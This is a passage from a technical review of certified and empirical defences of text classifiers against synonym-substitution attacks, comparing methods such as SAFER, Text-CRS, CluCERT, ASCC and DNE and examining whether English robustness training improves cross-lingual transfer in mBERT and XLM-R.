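A 20-word sentence with 100 possible replacements per word has 10⁴⁰ copies, so nobody can compute the vote shares exactly. Ye and colleagues draw *n* = 5,000 random copies, count the votes and subtract a safety allowance from the estimated result:

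allowance = 2 √( (ln(1/*δ*) + ln(number of labels)) / 2*n* ).

Here *δ* is the accepted chance of certifying an input that should have failed, which they set at 1%. For two labels and 5,000 copies, the allowance is 0.046. In the example with five replaceable words, the estimated lead exceeds 2*q*_X by 0.08, which is more than the allowance, so the review still passes. With 1,000 copies, the allowance would be 0.10 and the same review would fail. Using more copies can therefore raise certified accuracy without changing the classifier, but it takes more computation.

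The guarantee applies to the exact vote shares, but a deployed system has to estimate them for each answer. If the worst attack in the example left a true vote of 54% to 46%, a system that sampled only 100 copies would return the wrong label about one time in five. With 5,000 copies, this error would be very rare, but each answer would require 5,000 runs of the classifier.

### Comparison with interval bounds

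Two 2019 papers, one by Robin Jia and colleagues and the other by Po-Sen Huang and colleagues, had already certified text classifiers against synonym substitution. Both used interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of every number inside the network. In the previous section's example, the small classifier had weights (2, −1) and the sentence was at (0.6, 0.4). If the listed synonyms can move the first number anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5, the score lies between 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1. It stays above zero, so no listed synonym can flip the label.

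A real network repeats this calculation layer by layer. The result involves no sampling and no 1% error. But the ranges treat each number separately, so they include combinations that no actual synonym produces, and this excess grows with depth. The method also needs access to the network's structure. According to Ye and colleagues, it requires one embedding per word as input, which excludes models that read characters or, like BERT, word pieces.

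They compared the methods on 1,250 IMDB reviews and 6,500 Amazon reviews with five possible labels, using a convolutional network (CNN), a fairly small model that scans short runs of consecutive words. The attacker could change every word at once. The figures are certified accuracy in percent.

| Method | Classifier | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Jia and colleagues) | CNN | 79.74 | 14.00 |
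| Interval bounds (Po-Sen Huang and colleagues) | CNN | 78.74 | 12.36 |
| SAFER | CNN | 81.16 | 24.92 |
| SAFER | Character-level CNN | 82.03 | not reported |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35 | not reported |

With the same kind of network, SAFER's lead on IMDB is 1.4 points, or about 18 of the 1,250 reviews. Sampling error on a test of this size is about one point, so the lead is weak evidence of an advantage. The higher figure for BERT shows the benefit of being able to use a stronger classifier.

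The gap on Amazon is much larger, but all three figures are poor. A classifier that gave every review the most common of the five labels would be right at least 20% of the time, and no substitution could change its answer. Its certified accuracy would beat both interval methods and come close to SAFER's. For five-way ratings, certification against an attacker who can change every word still barely worked.

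### Choosing the size of the perturbation set

Ye and colleagues varied *K*, the largest number of words in a perturbation set, for the CNN on IMDB.

| *K* | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 | 22.9 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 | 6.9 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 | 4.9 |
| 1000 | 67.54 | 65.13 | 2.4 |

As *K* grows, the perturbation sets of neighbouring words overlap more and *q*_X shrinks, so the gap between clean and certified accuracy narrows. But the replacements also become less similar to the original words, and at *K* = 1000 the copies lose so much meaning that the vote is often wrong. Certified accuracy peaks at *K* = 100, where the vote is still nearly as accurate as with the smallest sets.

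### Does the guarantee cover TextFooler?

SAFER, applied to BERT, certifies 87.35% of the IMDB reviews, so Ye and colleagues conclude that its accuracy under TextFooler's attack must be at least that high. They compare this with an ordinary BERT's 20.1% accuracy under the same attack.

The conclusion follows only if the attacker takes every replacement from SAFER's synonym sets, and the published TextFooler doesn't. It accepts words with a cosine similarity as low as 0.7, while SAFER requires at least 0.8, and the two measure similarity in different spaces. After counter-fitting, SAFER also applies "all-but-the-top", a step that removes the few directions that dominate all the vectors, so the same pair of words can have a different similarity in each space. TextFooler's checks on part of speech and sentence meaning remove some candidates, but the rest may still fall outside SAFER's sets.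 Ye and colleagues also don't specify which list their own attack on the ordinary BERT used.

One swap from outside the list can void a certificate. In the 95% to 5% example, the test allows a *q*_X of up to 0.45. Swapping one word for an unlisted one whose perturbation set shares only half its members with the original's raises *q*_X to 0.5. An unrelated word's set may share none, and then the vote on the original sentence gives no information about the vote on the altered one.

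The SAFER paper leaves attacks that use words outside its list to future work, and suggests adding a token for unknown words to every synonym set as a crude fix. Li and colleagues withheld the attacker's synonyms from every defence because attacks can come from outside the list. They note that every certified method they considered assumes that attacker and defender share a list, except one that hides random words instead of swapping them. The 87.35% figure is therefore a valid lower bound against an attacker who keeps to SAFER's list, but not against TextFooler.

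### Voting at test time and augmentation in training

Ye and colleagues use random synonyms twice. During training, they replace the words of each batch at random and train the classifier on the altered sentences, which is synonym augmentation. At test time, they let the classifier vote on altered copies. The guarantee comes entirely from the vote. The theorem holds for any underlying classifier, including one that has never processed an altered sentence, but such a classifier would make more mistakes on the copies and win fewer votes by a safe margin. Augmentation makes the margins larger. (With BERT, Ye and colleagues trained only the top layer this way and left the rest of the model as pretraining had produced it.)

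A classifier trained with synonym augmentation but used in the ordinary way gives a single answer for each text and no certificate. Suppose it labels 95% of the random copies of a review correctly. An attacker succeeds by finding one of the other 5% among the allowed substitutions. Under voting, that copy is one wrong vote among thousands, so the attacker has to find a sentence for which the classifier mislabels most of the random copies.

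The best available measurement of augmentation alone seems to be accidental. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) compares its own defence with SAFER under TextFooler, with no added limit on how many words the attack could change. SAFER with BERT scored 23.8% on IMDB, far below the supposed minimum of 87.35%. Moon and colleagues probably ran the augmented classifier without the vote, because they list SAFER's running time at test as equal to that of an ordinary classifier, and a vote over thousands of copies, or even ten, could not be that fast.

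On that reading, augmentation alone gives partial resistance. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 93.5% to 74.1% on IMDB, and from 82.1% to 50.6% on AG News articles. Adding attacked sentences to the training data lowered the attack's success rates more, to 65.4% and 41.5%.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) did test SAFER with its vote, using sentences with which TextFooler had fooled an undefended BERT. SAFER gave a correct and certified answer on 83.8% of those from IMDB. However, TextFooler had written these sentences against a different model, and Yoo and Qi's experiments showed how much that overstates a defence's robustness. A test of the full method would run TextFooler's search against the vote itself, which neither group appears to have done.

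### Later methods

Text-CRS and smoothing with masked inference both use voting, as SAFER does, but with different noise. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends voting to large language models that the defender can access only by sending text. The methods certify different things, so a higher figure for one doesn't mean it is stronger than another.

| Method | What the certificate covers | Altered copies per input | Accepted error |
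|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Swaps from a fixed list, at every position at once | 5,000 | 1% |
| Text-CRS | A limited total amount of swapping, reordering, insertion or deletion | 100,100 | 0.1% |
| Masked inference | Any shift of the embeddings within a fixed distance | 5, or 55 if the first vote is unclear | none stated |
| CluCERT | A limited number of changed words in a shortened input | 1,000 | 5% |

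**Text-CRS.** SAFER draws every word in a perturbation set with equal probability, so a distant neighbour of "good" replaces it as often as a close one. Zhang and colleagues rank each word's synonyms by similarity and draw the closer ones more often. They measure an attack in steps along this ranking. Replacing one word with its closest synonym costs one step, replacing another with its fourth-closest costs four, and the total is the size of the attack. If the correct label has a vote share *p*_A and the runner-up *p*_B, no attack of up to

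max { ln(*p*_A / *p*_B) / 2*ε*, −ln(1 − *p*_A + *p*_B) / *ε* }

steps can change the answer. The constant *ε* equals 5 divided by the number of synonyms considered. With 100 synonyms and votes of 95% to 5%, the limit is 46 steps. An attacker could replace eleven words with their fourth-closest synonyms and be certain to fail.

SAFER's certificate, by contrast, covers changes to every word at once. Text-CRS can rarely do this for long texts. Even if all 100,000 copies used for certification received the same label, the limit with 100 synonyms would be about 178 steps, less than one step per word in an average IMDB review. Using 250 synonyms raises the limit to about 444 steps, but the stronger noise lowers accuracy. With BERT on IMDB, certified accuracy was 89.6% with 50 synonyms and 78.8% with 250.

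Zhang and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than SAFER in every setting, but their figures have SAFER ahead in one of the 18, at 82.8% to 82.6%. The comparison also doesn't fix the number of steps an input must withstand to count as certified, and in their separate curves accuracy falls as that number rises.

Their claim of a 64% improvement over earlier methods should be read with even more caution. It is an average over five attacks, and SAFER counts as zero on the four that add, delete or reorder words because it can't certify them. On TextFooler, the only attack both methods certify, the averages are 88.0% and 86.5%.

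The main advance of Text-CRS is that it certifies against a wider range of attacks. It handles reordering by shuffling words within groups, insertion by adding random noise to the embeddings, and deletion by dropping words at random. The insertion version also covers substitution, reordering and deletion, but is less accurate. For insertion, the limit is a distance between embeddings, which is harder to interpret. A limit of 2 covers about 53% of random insertions among a word's five closest neighbours in BERT's embedding space, but only 11% among its 50 closest.

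**Smoothing with masked inference.** Moon and colleagues add random noise to the numbers inside the network, at three or four of its layers. They then find the words that most affect the loss, hide a few of them and classify the remaining text. They first do five noisy runs. If the predictions don't agree clearly enough, they do 50 more, each with a different random choice of hidden words.

The theory certifies that the answer stays the same if the embeddings move by less than a certain distance. Moon and colleagues concede that an attacked sentence is not guaranteed to lie within that distance, so the certificate can't be turned into a guarantee about synonyms. They report no certified accuracy. The formula for the distance is also doubtful. For noise at a single layer, the distance shrinks as the noise grows, whereas in the standard result, which they also quote, it grows in proportion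 to the noise.

The case for the method is therefore experimental. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5.9% to 56.4%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 90.6% to 92.2%. When words weren't hidden, accuracy under attack was only 34.9%, so a good part of the gain comes from a step that the theorem doesn't cover. Training takes about 1.9 times as long as for an ordinary classifier, and prediction takes 3.5 times as long.

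Voting can make a defence look stronger than it is. If the system returns only the winning label, TextFooler has no scores to guide its search and can miss damaging substitutions. Moon and colleagues therefore let the attack see averaged scores. With a plain majority vote, accuracy rose further, from 56.4% to 77.2%, but an attack designed to work from labels alone might undo much of that increase.

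Wang and colleagues apply CluCERT to ChatGPT-3.5 without access to the model's internals. The method first uses a language model to pick out the most important words of the input and discards the rest. It then makes copies of the shortened input, and in each copy it keeps a random selection of words and replaces the others with synonyms, mainly from WordNet. Finally, it groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group, and the language model labels each copy in that group.

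The certificate gives a number of words that an attacker can change without effect, whatever the replacements are. Let *n* be the length of the shortened input, *s* the number of words that each copy keeps and *d* the number that the attacker changes. The chance that a copy keeps at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(*n* − *d*, *s*) / C(*n*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) counts the ways to choose *s* words out of *n*. The test passes if the lead in the vote exceeds 2*γ*Δ, where *γ* is the chance that the answer differs once a copy does contain a changed word. Take ten words, of which each copy keeps three, and votes of 95% to 5%. For one changed word Δ is 0.3, and the test passes. For two it is 0.53, and the test fails even if *γ* is 0.95.

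This reasoning has a gap because it assumes that a copy of the original and a copy of the attacked text are identical whenever neither keeps a changed word. CluCERT replaces each word with synonyms of that same word, so an attacker who changes a word also changes its possible replacements, and the copies can differ even when neither keeps that word. SAFER measures this effect with the overlap *q*ₓ, but CluCERT's bound has no corresponding term. Wang and colleagues also approximate *γ* by the winning label's vote share, assuming independence, although their proof requires the worst case. Finally, an attacker who edits the full text may change which words survive the shortening, which the certificate doesn't cover. CluCERT's numbers are therefore better read as estimates than as guarantees.

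CluCERT certifies robustness to an average of 1.58 changed words on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, and 3.51 on AG News. SelfDenoise, an earlier method in which a language model fills in the replaced words, certifies 1.38 and 3.08. In tests on Vicuna, a smaller open model, the TextBugger attack still succeeded against 41.3% of SST-2 reviews and 29.8% of news articles with CluCERT in place.

CluCERT processes an input about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise because it looks up synonyms instead of generating them with a language model. The labelling step still takes a lot of computation, since a single classification can require up to 1,000 calls to the language model.

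## How does a robust region form around an embedding?

The robust region of an embedding is the set of points around it where the classifier's answer stays the same. Every classifier has such a region around each input, but ordinary training does not control its size. In the earlier example, the weights were (2, −1) and the score was 0.8. An L-infinity shift of size *ε* lowers that score by at most 3*ε*, because the absolute weights add up to 3. The label therefore stays the same for every shift smaller than 0.8 / 3 ≈ 0.27. One update on the clean input increases this radius to 0.29, and one update on the attacked input increases it to 0.32. The update on the attacked input has a larger effect because it raises the score more and reduces the sum of the absolute weights to 2.90, whereas the clean update increases that sum to 3.03.

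A deep network has no such formula, because its boundary between labels can bend anywhere. But approximating the loss near a training example shows which property each kind of training encourages.

### Worst-case shifts penalise slope

For a small *ε*, the worst L-infinity shift raises the loss by about *ε*‖*g*‖₁, where ‖*g*‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient *g*. Adversarial training is therefore approximately the same as minimising

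*L*(*E*) + *ε*‖*g*‖₁.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves this to first order. It also shows that the weight drops to *ε*/2 when half of the loss comes from clean inputs.

The added term penalizes a steep loss around each training example. To reduce this penalty, training has to flatten the loss in every direction, which pushes the decision boundary away from the example.

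The approximation is accurate only for small shifts. In the two-number example with *ε* = 0.3, the formula predicts that the worst shift raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.65, but the true value is 0.74. In a deep network, the loss can also be flat at the training example and rise steeply just beyond it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions matched their experiments well, but they tested image classifiers with changes too small for people to notice. The shift from a word to its synonym may be much larger.

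Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, so training had flattened the networks mainly around the training images. If text classifiers behave the same way, the robust regions around new sentences will be smaller than those around training sentences. This matters for transfer because every French sentence is new to a classifier trained on English.

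### Random noise penalises curvature

Now suppose that each number in *E* moves by an independent random amount, drawn uniformly between −*ε* and *ε*. The straight-line approximation of the loss can't describe the effect, because the average shift is zero and the rises cancel the falls. The next term of the approximation uses the Hessian *H*, the table of second derivatives, which records how fast the slope itself changes:

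*L*(*E* + *δ*) ≈ *L*(*E*) + *g* · *δ* + ½ Σ *Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ*.

On average, *g* · *δ* vanishes, and so does every product of two different numbers *δᵢδⱼ*. Only the squares remain, and the average of *δᵢ*² is *ε*²/3. The expected loss is therefore about

*L*(*E*) + (*ε*²/6) × trace(*H*),

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of *H*. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, give the general rule, which is half the variance of the noise times the trace. They credit it to earlier work by Christopher Bishop.

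The curvature penalty is large where the loss curves upwards on all sides, as happens when the boundary wraps tightly around a training example. Reducing it smooths the boundary and removes these pockets. But a straight boundary that passes close to the example on one side adds little to the penalty, because random shifts rarely point straight at the boundary. In the two-number example, noise with *ε* = 0.3 raises the average loss by only 0.016, while the worst shift of the same size raises it by 0.37. Halving *ε* halves the slope penalty but cuts the curvature penalty to a quarter.

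However, the two penalties overlap. For a squared-error loss, Rifai and colleagues split the trace into the squared slope of the classifier's output and a second term that can be negative. Noise therefore also discourages steepness, but less reliably, because the second term can reward high curvature. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) shows that the curvature penalty exactly equals the squared slope of the loss for a single-neuron classifier with a log-likelihood loss.

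The formula doesn't fit synonym augmentation because a word's synonyms don't surround it evenly, so the average shift is not zero. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) expands the loss for noise that erases random parts of an image, and a slope term remains alongside the curvature term. By the same reasoning, synonym augmentation should penalise slope in the average direction of a word's synonyms and have little effect in other directions.

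### Norm balls and convex hulls

A norm ball contains every point within a fixed distance of the embedding, whatever lies there. A convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains a given set of points. For a word with synonym embeddings *s*₁, …, *s*ₘ (the word itself included), the hull consists of all weighted averages

*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*s*ₘ, with no weight below zero and all weights adding up to 1.

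Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word sits at (0, 0), its two synonyms at (0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4), and its French translation at (0.25, 0.2). The hull is the triangle whose corners are the word and its two synonyms. The translation lies inside the triangle because it equals 0.27 times the word plus 0.31 times the first synonym plus 0.42 times the second.

An L-infinity ball around the word is a square, and it must grow to *ε* = 0.25 to reach the translation. At that size it also covers (−0.25, −0.2), on the opposite side of the word from both synonyms, where there may be an unrelated word or even an antonym. Training would force the classifier to give that word the same label as the original. The square still contains neither synonym. Including both requires *ε* = 0.4, which gives the square about ten times the area of the triangle.

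The shapes also lead to different penalties. Suppose the loss rises towards the lower left, with gradient (−1, −0.5). The ball with *ε* = 0.25 adds a penalty of 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. The hull adds none, because moving towards either synonym lowers the loss. So training on the hull doesn't penalize the classifier for reacting strongly in directions where the word has no synonyms.

The hull fills much less of the embedding space than a two-dimensional drawing suggests. A word with eight synonyms spans a hull of at most eight dimensions, while a typical word vector has 300. The hull has no thickness in the remaining directions, so a translation will almost never lie exactly inside it. At best, the translation lies close to the hull and the classifier gives the same answer slightly outside it.

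### Training on the hull

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, adapted adversarial training to the hull. Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), searches over the weights *w* instead of over shifts. It computes the weights from unrestricted numbers with a softmax, a function that always returns positive weights adding up to 1, so the search can't leave the hull and needs no projection. For each batch of sentences it proceeds as follows:

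1. It takes ten gradient steps on the weights to find the mixture of synonyms that changes the classifier's prediction most.
2. During this search, an entropy penalty pushes the weight towards a single synonym, so that the result stays close to a real word.
3. It updates the classifier so that it labels the clean sentence correctly and predicts nearly the same for the mixture.

Dong and colleagues compared the hull with an L2 ball and with an axis-aligned box, the shape that interval bound propagation uses. In the example, the box would be the square from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.4). They tested two small networks, an LSTM (which processes a text word by word) and a CNN, on 1,000 IMDB film reviews, using the population-based attack by Alzantot and colleagues. The figures are accuracy in percent.

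| Training region | LSTM, clean | LSTM, attacked | CNN, clean | CNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 1.0 | 87.2 | 7.0 |
| L2 ball | 84.6 | 20.1 | 84.5 | 36.7 |
| Box | 76.8 | 64.7 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Hull (ASCC) | 82.5 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 78.2 |

The hull clearly beats the ball here, even though Dong and colleagues reported the ball's best result from several radii. The hull's lead over the box is large for the LSTM but small for the CNN, and only the box comes with a certificate. The entropy penalty matters mostly against PWWS, an attack that ranks words by importance and replaces them greedily. Under PWWS, the CNN's accuracy was 61.6% without the penalty and 75.7% with the penalty at its chosen strength.

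The method lowers clean accuracy much more on a stronger model. Training BERT with ASCC raised its accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered its clean accuracy on IMDB from 92.2% to 77.5%.

ASCC changes the embeddings as well as the classifier, because training on a mixture of synonyms updates the vector of each synonym in it. Dong and colleagues froze the trained word vectors and used them to train an ordinary LSTM without any defence. It scored 73.4% under attack, compared with 7.9% for one built on GloVe vectors. Much of the robustness therefore came from the positions of the word vectors. A region can protect more synonyms either by growing or because training moves the synonyms into it.

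*Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) combines random points in the hull with a worst-case search. The method, DNE, draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random weights that add up to 1. One parameter controls whether the points fall near single words or near the average of all the words. From each random point, DNE takes three gradient steps towards a higher loss and trains on every point along the way.

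DNE also widens the hull during training to include synonyms of synonyms, for the same reason that SAFER uses wide perturbation sets. At test time, DNE draws 16 random points from the ordinary hull of each word and takes a vote in which more confident predictions count for more.

On IMDB, an LSTM trained with DNE had 82.8% accuracy under the population-based attack, compared with 0.2% for ordinary training and 64.3% for interval bounds, and its clean accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 87.5%. On SNLI, DNE raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 19.9% to 62.7% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues then removed DNE's components one at a time and tested the CNN on IMDB validation reviews.

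| Variant of DNE | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.2 | 75.4 |
| Without synonyms of synonyms | 86.1 | 30.4 |
| Without the worst-case search | 87.8 | 40.8 |
| Without moving synonyms' embeddings together | 86.2 | 62.6 |
| Without the vote | 85.8 | 66.0 |

The width of the region mattered most and the vote least. The interior of the hull also seems to matter. Accuracy under attack was 54.6% when the search started from a randomly chosen neighbouring word and 78.2% when it started from a random mixture with evenly distributed weights. The mixtures lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

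Zhou and colleagues also tested a scaled-down variant of SAFER, with random synonyms in training, a vote over 16 copies of the text at test time, and perturbation sets no wider than the attacker's synonym sets. The LSTM version was only 35.5% accurate on IMDB under the population-based attack. This is the closest available test of an attack that searches against a SAFER-style vote, but it leaves out the wide perturbation sets that SAFER depends on.

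Neither hull method comes with a proof of robustness within its region. Zhou and colleagues write that minimising the worst-case error makes the classifier robust throughout the hull "with high probability", but they give no bound and acknowledge that DNE has no certificate. In most of these tests, the attacker also used the synonym list that defined the hull. In the 2021 benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues, DNE did about as well as adversarial training with a wide ball when it had the attacker's list, but far worse without it. The hull's advantage therefore depends on knowing which words the attacker will use, and an English synonym list does not include translations.

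### Failed transfer as an adversarial example

Huang and colleagues compare a failed transfer with an adversarial example, assuming that the shift *δ* between a sentence and its translation is small. The multilingual encoder produces four vectors each for "this is a cat" and "Ceci est un chat", and *δ* is the English vectors minus the French ones, position by position. Words with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so each of the four parts of *δ* should be small.

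Even then, robust training on English may not prevent failed transfers, because it makes the classifier stable around the English training sentences, and the French test sentences are not translations of them. But we can reasonably expect a benefit if *δ* is a small shift, which requires the two sentences to have the same word order, the same length and nearby embeddings.

Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that both languages have the same word order. This holds for their example but fails for "a black cat" and "un chat noir", where the subtraction pairs "black" with "chat" and "cat" with "noir". These differences measure a change of meaning as well as a change of language.

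In a preliminary test on PAWS-X, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, they randomly swapped neighbouring words in the English training sentences with a probability of 10%. They report an average accuracy of 83.5% across seven languages, compared with 83.4% without swaps, though their figures for the individual languages average 84.0%. The gains were in Japanese (1.2 points), Korean (2.5) and Chinese (1.6), while Spanish lost 0.5, so word order may matter more for languages far from English. But PAWS-X was a poor choice for this test, because its pairs are made by scrambling words and a swap can change whether two sentences mean the same thing.

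Subtracting position by position also requires both sentences to have the same number of vectors, which Huang and colleagues don't discuss. "Potato" is one word in English and three in French ("pomme de terre"), and an encoder that splits rare words into pieces may produce still more vectors. Shifting embeddings and swapping synonyms one for one both leave a sentence's length and order unchanged, so this kind of robust training doesn't directly prepare a classifier for such differences.

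One way to avoid the problem is to compare a single vector per sentence. *Feature Aggregation in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Using Multilingual BERT* (2022) did this for 20 sets of parallel XNLI sentences, in English and 14 other languages. Versions of the model with a higher average cosine similarity between English and the other languages also transferred more accurately. This supports the idea that closeness helps, but the comparison covers only 20 sets and a handful of model variants.

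The most direct measurement of the distance between translated words is in *Inducing Language-Agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2020), which compared 500 German-English word translations from parallel sentences with random word pairs. In the last layer of XLM-R, the translations had a cosine similarity close to 1, but so did the random pairs. In mBERT, some translations had low similarity. Cosine similarity was therefore a poor way to tell translations from unrelated words in both encoders.

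The size of a robust region is a distance, while cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. If both vectors have length *r*, their squared distance is 2*r*²(1 − cosine), so either measure can be calculated from the other. The encoders normalise their outputs, which keeps the lengths roughly constant. *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) reports that distance and cosine gave similar results for the models it evaluated.

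For XLM-R, the translation is close to the original word, but a ball large enough to reach it would probably also contain many unrelated words. For mBERT, the encoder that Huang and colleagues used, some translations are so far away that a ball reaching them could not fairly be called small. The 2020 study could separate translations from random pairs adequately after normalising the vectors and mapping one language's space onto the other's. The embeddings therefore contain information about translation, but plain distance, which a ball relies on, doesn't capture much of it. These measurements are of pretrained encoders, and fine-tuning on a task can move the vectors.

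These experiments have not so far shown that robust regions contain translations. Huang and colleagues draw the regions as circles around "this", "ceci" and "这", but they measure neither the size of a region nor the distance to a translation. They chose the radius of their balls from four values between 0.001 and 1, based on accuracy on English validation data. They hypothesize that the ideal regions look more like hulls than balls. However, ASCC and DNE build their hulls from input word vectors, while Huang and colleagues write their shifts as additions to the encoder's output. There a word's vector depends on its sentence, so a synonym has no fixed position and the hull changes with the context. Dong and colleagues did plot real data, projecting 300 attacked versions of the word "actually" onto two dimensions. Their plot shows that the entropy penalty moves the shifted vectors close to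 real synonyms, all of which are English.

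## Does training on English synonyms raise accuracy in other languages?

In tests by Huang and colleagues, replacing words in mBERT's English training data with synonyms raised its average accuracy in unseen languages by 2.4 points on one task and 1.7 on the other. Adversarial training and random noise helped on the first task and made almost no difference on the second. The synonym-altered data raised XLM-R's accuracy by only about 0.6 points.

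### The two tasks

In both tasks, the classifier compares two sentences. A typical hard pair in PAWS-X (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), the paraphrase task, would be "She flew from Paris to Rome" and "She flew from Rome to Paris", which a classifier that counts shared words would wrongly label as paraphrases. PAWS-X covers English, German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

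XNLI is the three-label task from the first section and covers 15 languages, including Swahili, Thai and Urdu. Given "A man is playing a guitar on stage", the sentence "A man is performing" follows, "The stage is empty" contradicts it, and "The man is famous" neither follows nor contradicts it.

The PAWS-X and XNLI test sentences in other languages are translations of the English ones, so the test content is the same in every language. *Multi-level Distillation of Semantic Knowledge for Pre-training Multilingual Language Model* (2022) reports 49,401 English training pairs and about 2,000 test pairs per language for PAWS-X, and 392,702 English training pairs for XNLI.

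Huang and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on the English pairs and chose all settings by accuracy on English validation data. They ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results. Tuning only on English makes the test realistic, because a developer with no labelled Korean text would have to do the same.

### Three ways of training

The adversarial version searches an L-infinity ball for the worst shift of the encoder's output, while the random perturbation version draws the shift uniformly from such a ball. Synonym augmentation instead changes the text, using the English synonym sets that Alzantot and colleagues built. For example, "This restaurant looks beautiful and its food is great" becomes "This restaurant looks pretty and its food is nice" in Huang and colleagues' illustration. Huang and colleagues made ten such copies of each PAWS-X example and three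 of each XNLI example.

The study uses the term "randomized smoothing" for both random perturbation and synonym augmentation, but it applies the random changes only in training. It describes no vote at test time, so SAFER's guarantee doesn't apply. It also reports no certified accuracy and includes no attacks in any language, so it is evidence of accuracy transfer only and doesn't show whether the classifier became harder to fool in French, Korean, or even English.

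### Average gains

The published averages include English, a training language, so the table also gives averages recomputed without it. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Training method | PAWS-X, all 7 | PAWS-X, 6 unseen | XNLI, all 15 | XNLI, 14 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.4 | 81.7 | 66.0 | 64.8 |
| Adversarial training | 84.0 | 82.4 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Random perturbation | 85.5 | 84.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 |
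| Synonym augmentation | 85.4 | 84.1 | 67.6 | 66.6 |

Huang and colleagues report average improvements of 2.1 points on PAWS-X and 1.6 on XNLI. Each figure is the gain from the best method for that task, which was random perturbation for PAWS-X and synonym augmentation for XNLI. Only synonym augmentation helped on both tasks.

Random perturbation left average accuracy on XNLI unchanged, but it raised accuracy slightly in most languages and lowered it by 2.5 points in Thai, 1.6 in Swahili and 1.2 in Turkish. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy in Thai and Swahili, the two languages in which plain mBERT was least accurate. Synonym augmentation raised accuracy in both.

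Synonym augmentation lowered accuracy in English by 0.2 points on PAWS-X and 1.3 on XNLI. The loss on XNLI is probably larger because listed synonyms are often only near-synonyms. For example, if both sentences of a pair contain "the food is great" and augmentation changes the first to "the food is good", the second no longer follows from the first, but the pair is still labeled as entailment. In *A Simple and Effective Method to Improve Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained mBERT on each original pair together with its altered copy. English accuracy was 82.1%, close to the 82.3% of ordinary training, and accuracy in the unseen languages for which they give figures was about the same as with Huang and colleagues' augmentation, so the loss in English may be avoidable.

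On XNLI, random perturbation had the highest English accuracy, at 82.6%, and synonym augmentation the lowest, at 81.0%. A developer who has only English labels and picks the method with the best English score would therefore reject synonym augmentation, the only method that helped in other languages.

### Which languages gained

The table gives the XNLI results for synonym augmentation, with languages ordered from closest to English to most distant. Huang and colleagues obtained this order from lang2vec, a tool that compares languages by features from a typological database.

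| Language | Ordinary (%) | Synonym augmentation (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.3 | 81.0 | −1.3 |
| Spanish | 74.3 | 74.7 | +0.4 |
| German | 70.8 | 71.8 | +1.0 |
| French | 73.7 | 74.2 | +0.5 |
| Bulgarian | 68.2 | 69.9 | +1.7 |
| Russian | 68.7 | 70.6 | +1.9 |
| Greek | 66.4 | 68.0 | +1.6 |
| Thai | 53.0 | 55.7 | +2.7 |
| Swahili | 50.0 | 51.1 | +1.1 |
| Vietnamese | 70.3 | 71.8 | +1.5 |
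| Arabic | 64.8 | 66.4 | +1.6 |
| Chinese | 69.2 | 71.4 | +2.2 |
| Hindi | 59.7 | 62.7 | +3.0 |
| Urdu | 57.7 | 60.9 | +3.2 |
| Turkish | 60.9 | 62.9 | +2.0 |

The gains are statistically significant for every unseen language except Spanish and French, and the same is true on PAWS-X. Accuracy there rose by 4.1 points in Korean, 4.0 in Japanese, 2.4 in both German and Chinese, 1.0 in French and 0.6 in Spanish. Each language has about 2,000 test pairs, so the Spanish gain is about 12 more correct pairs.

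Languages more distant from English gained more on both tasks. For the XNLI figures above, the rank correlation between distance and gain is about 0.73, where 1 means the two orders agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Part of the difference in gains arises because mBERT makes more mistakes in distant languages and so has more to correct. On PAWS-X, synonym augmentation removed about 16% of the errors in each of German, Japanese and Korean, although Japanese and Korean are more distant. The larger number of mistakes explains less of the difference on XNLI, where augmentation removed between 2% and 3% of the errors in Spanish, German and French but more than 7% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

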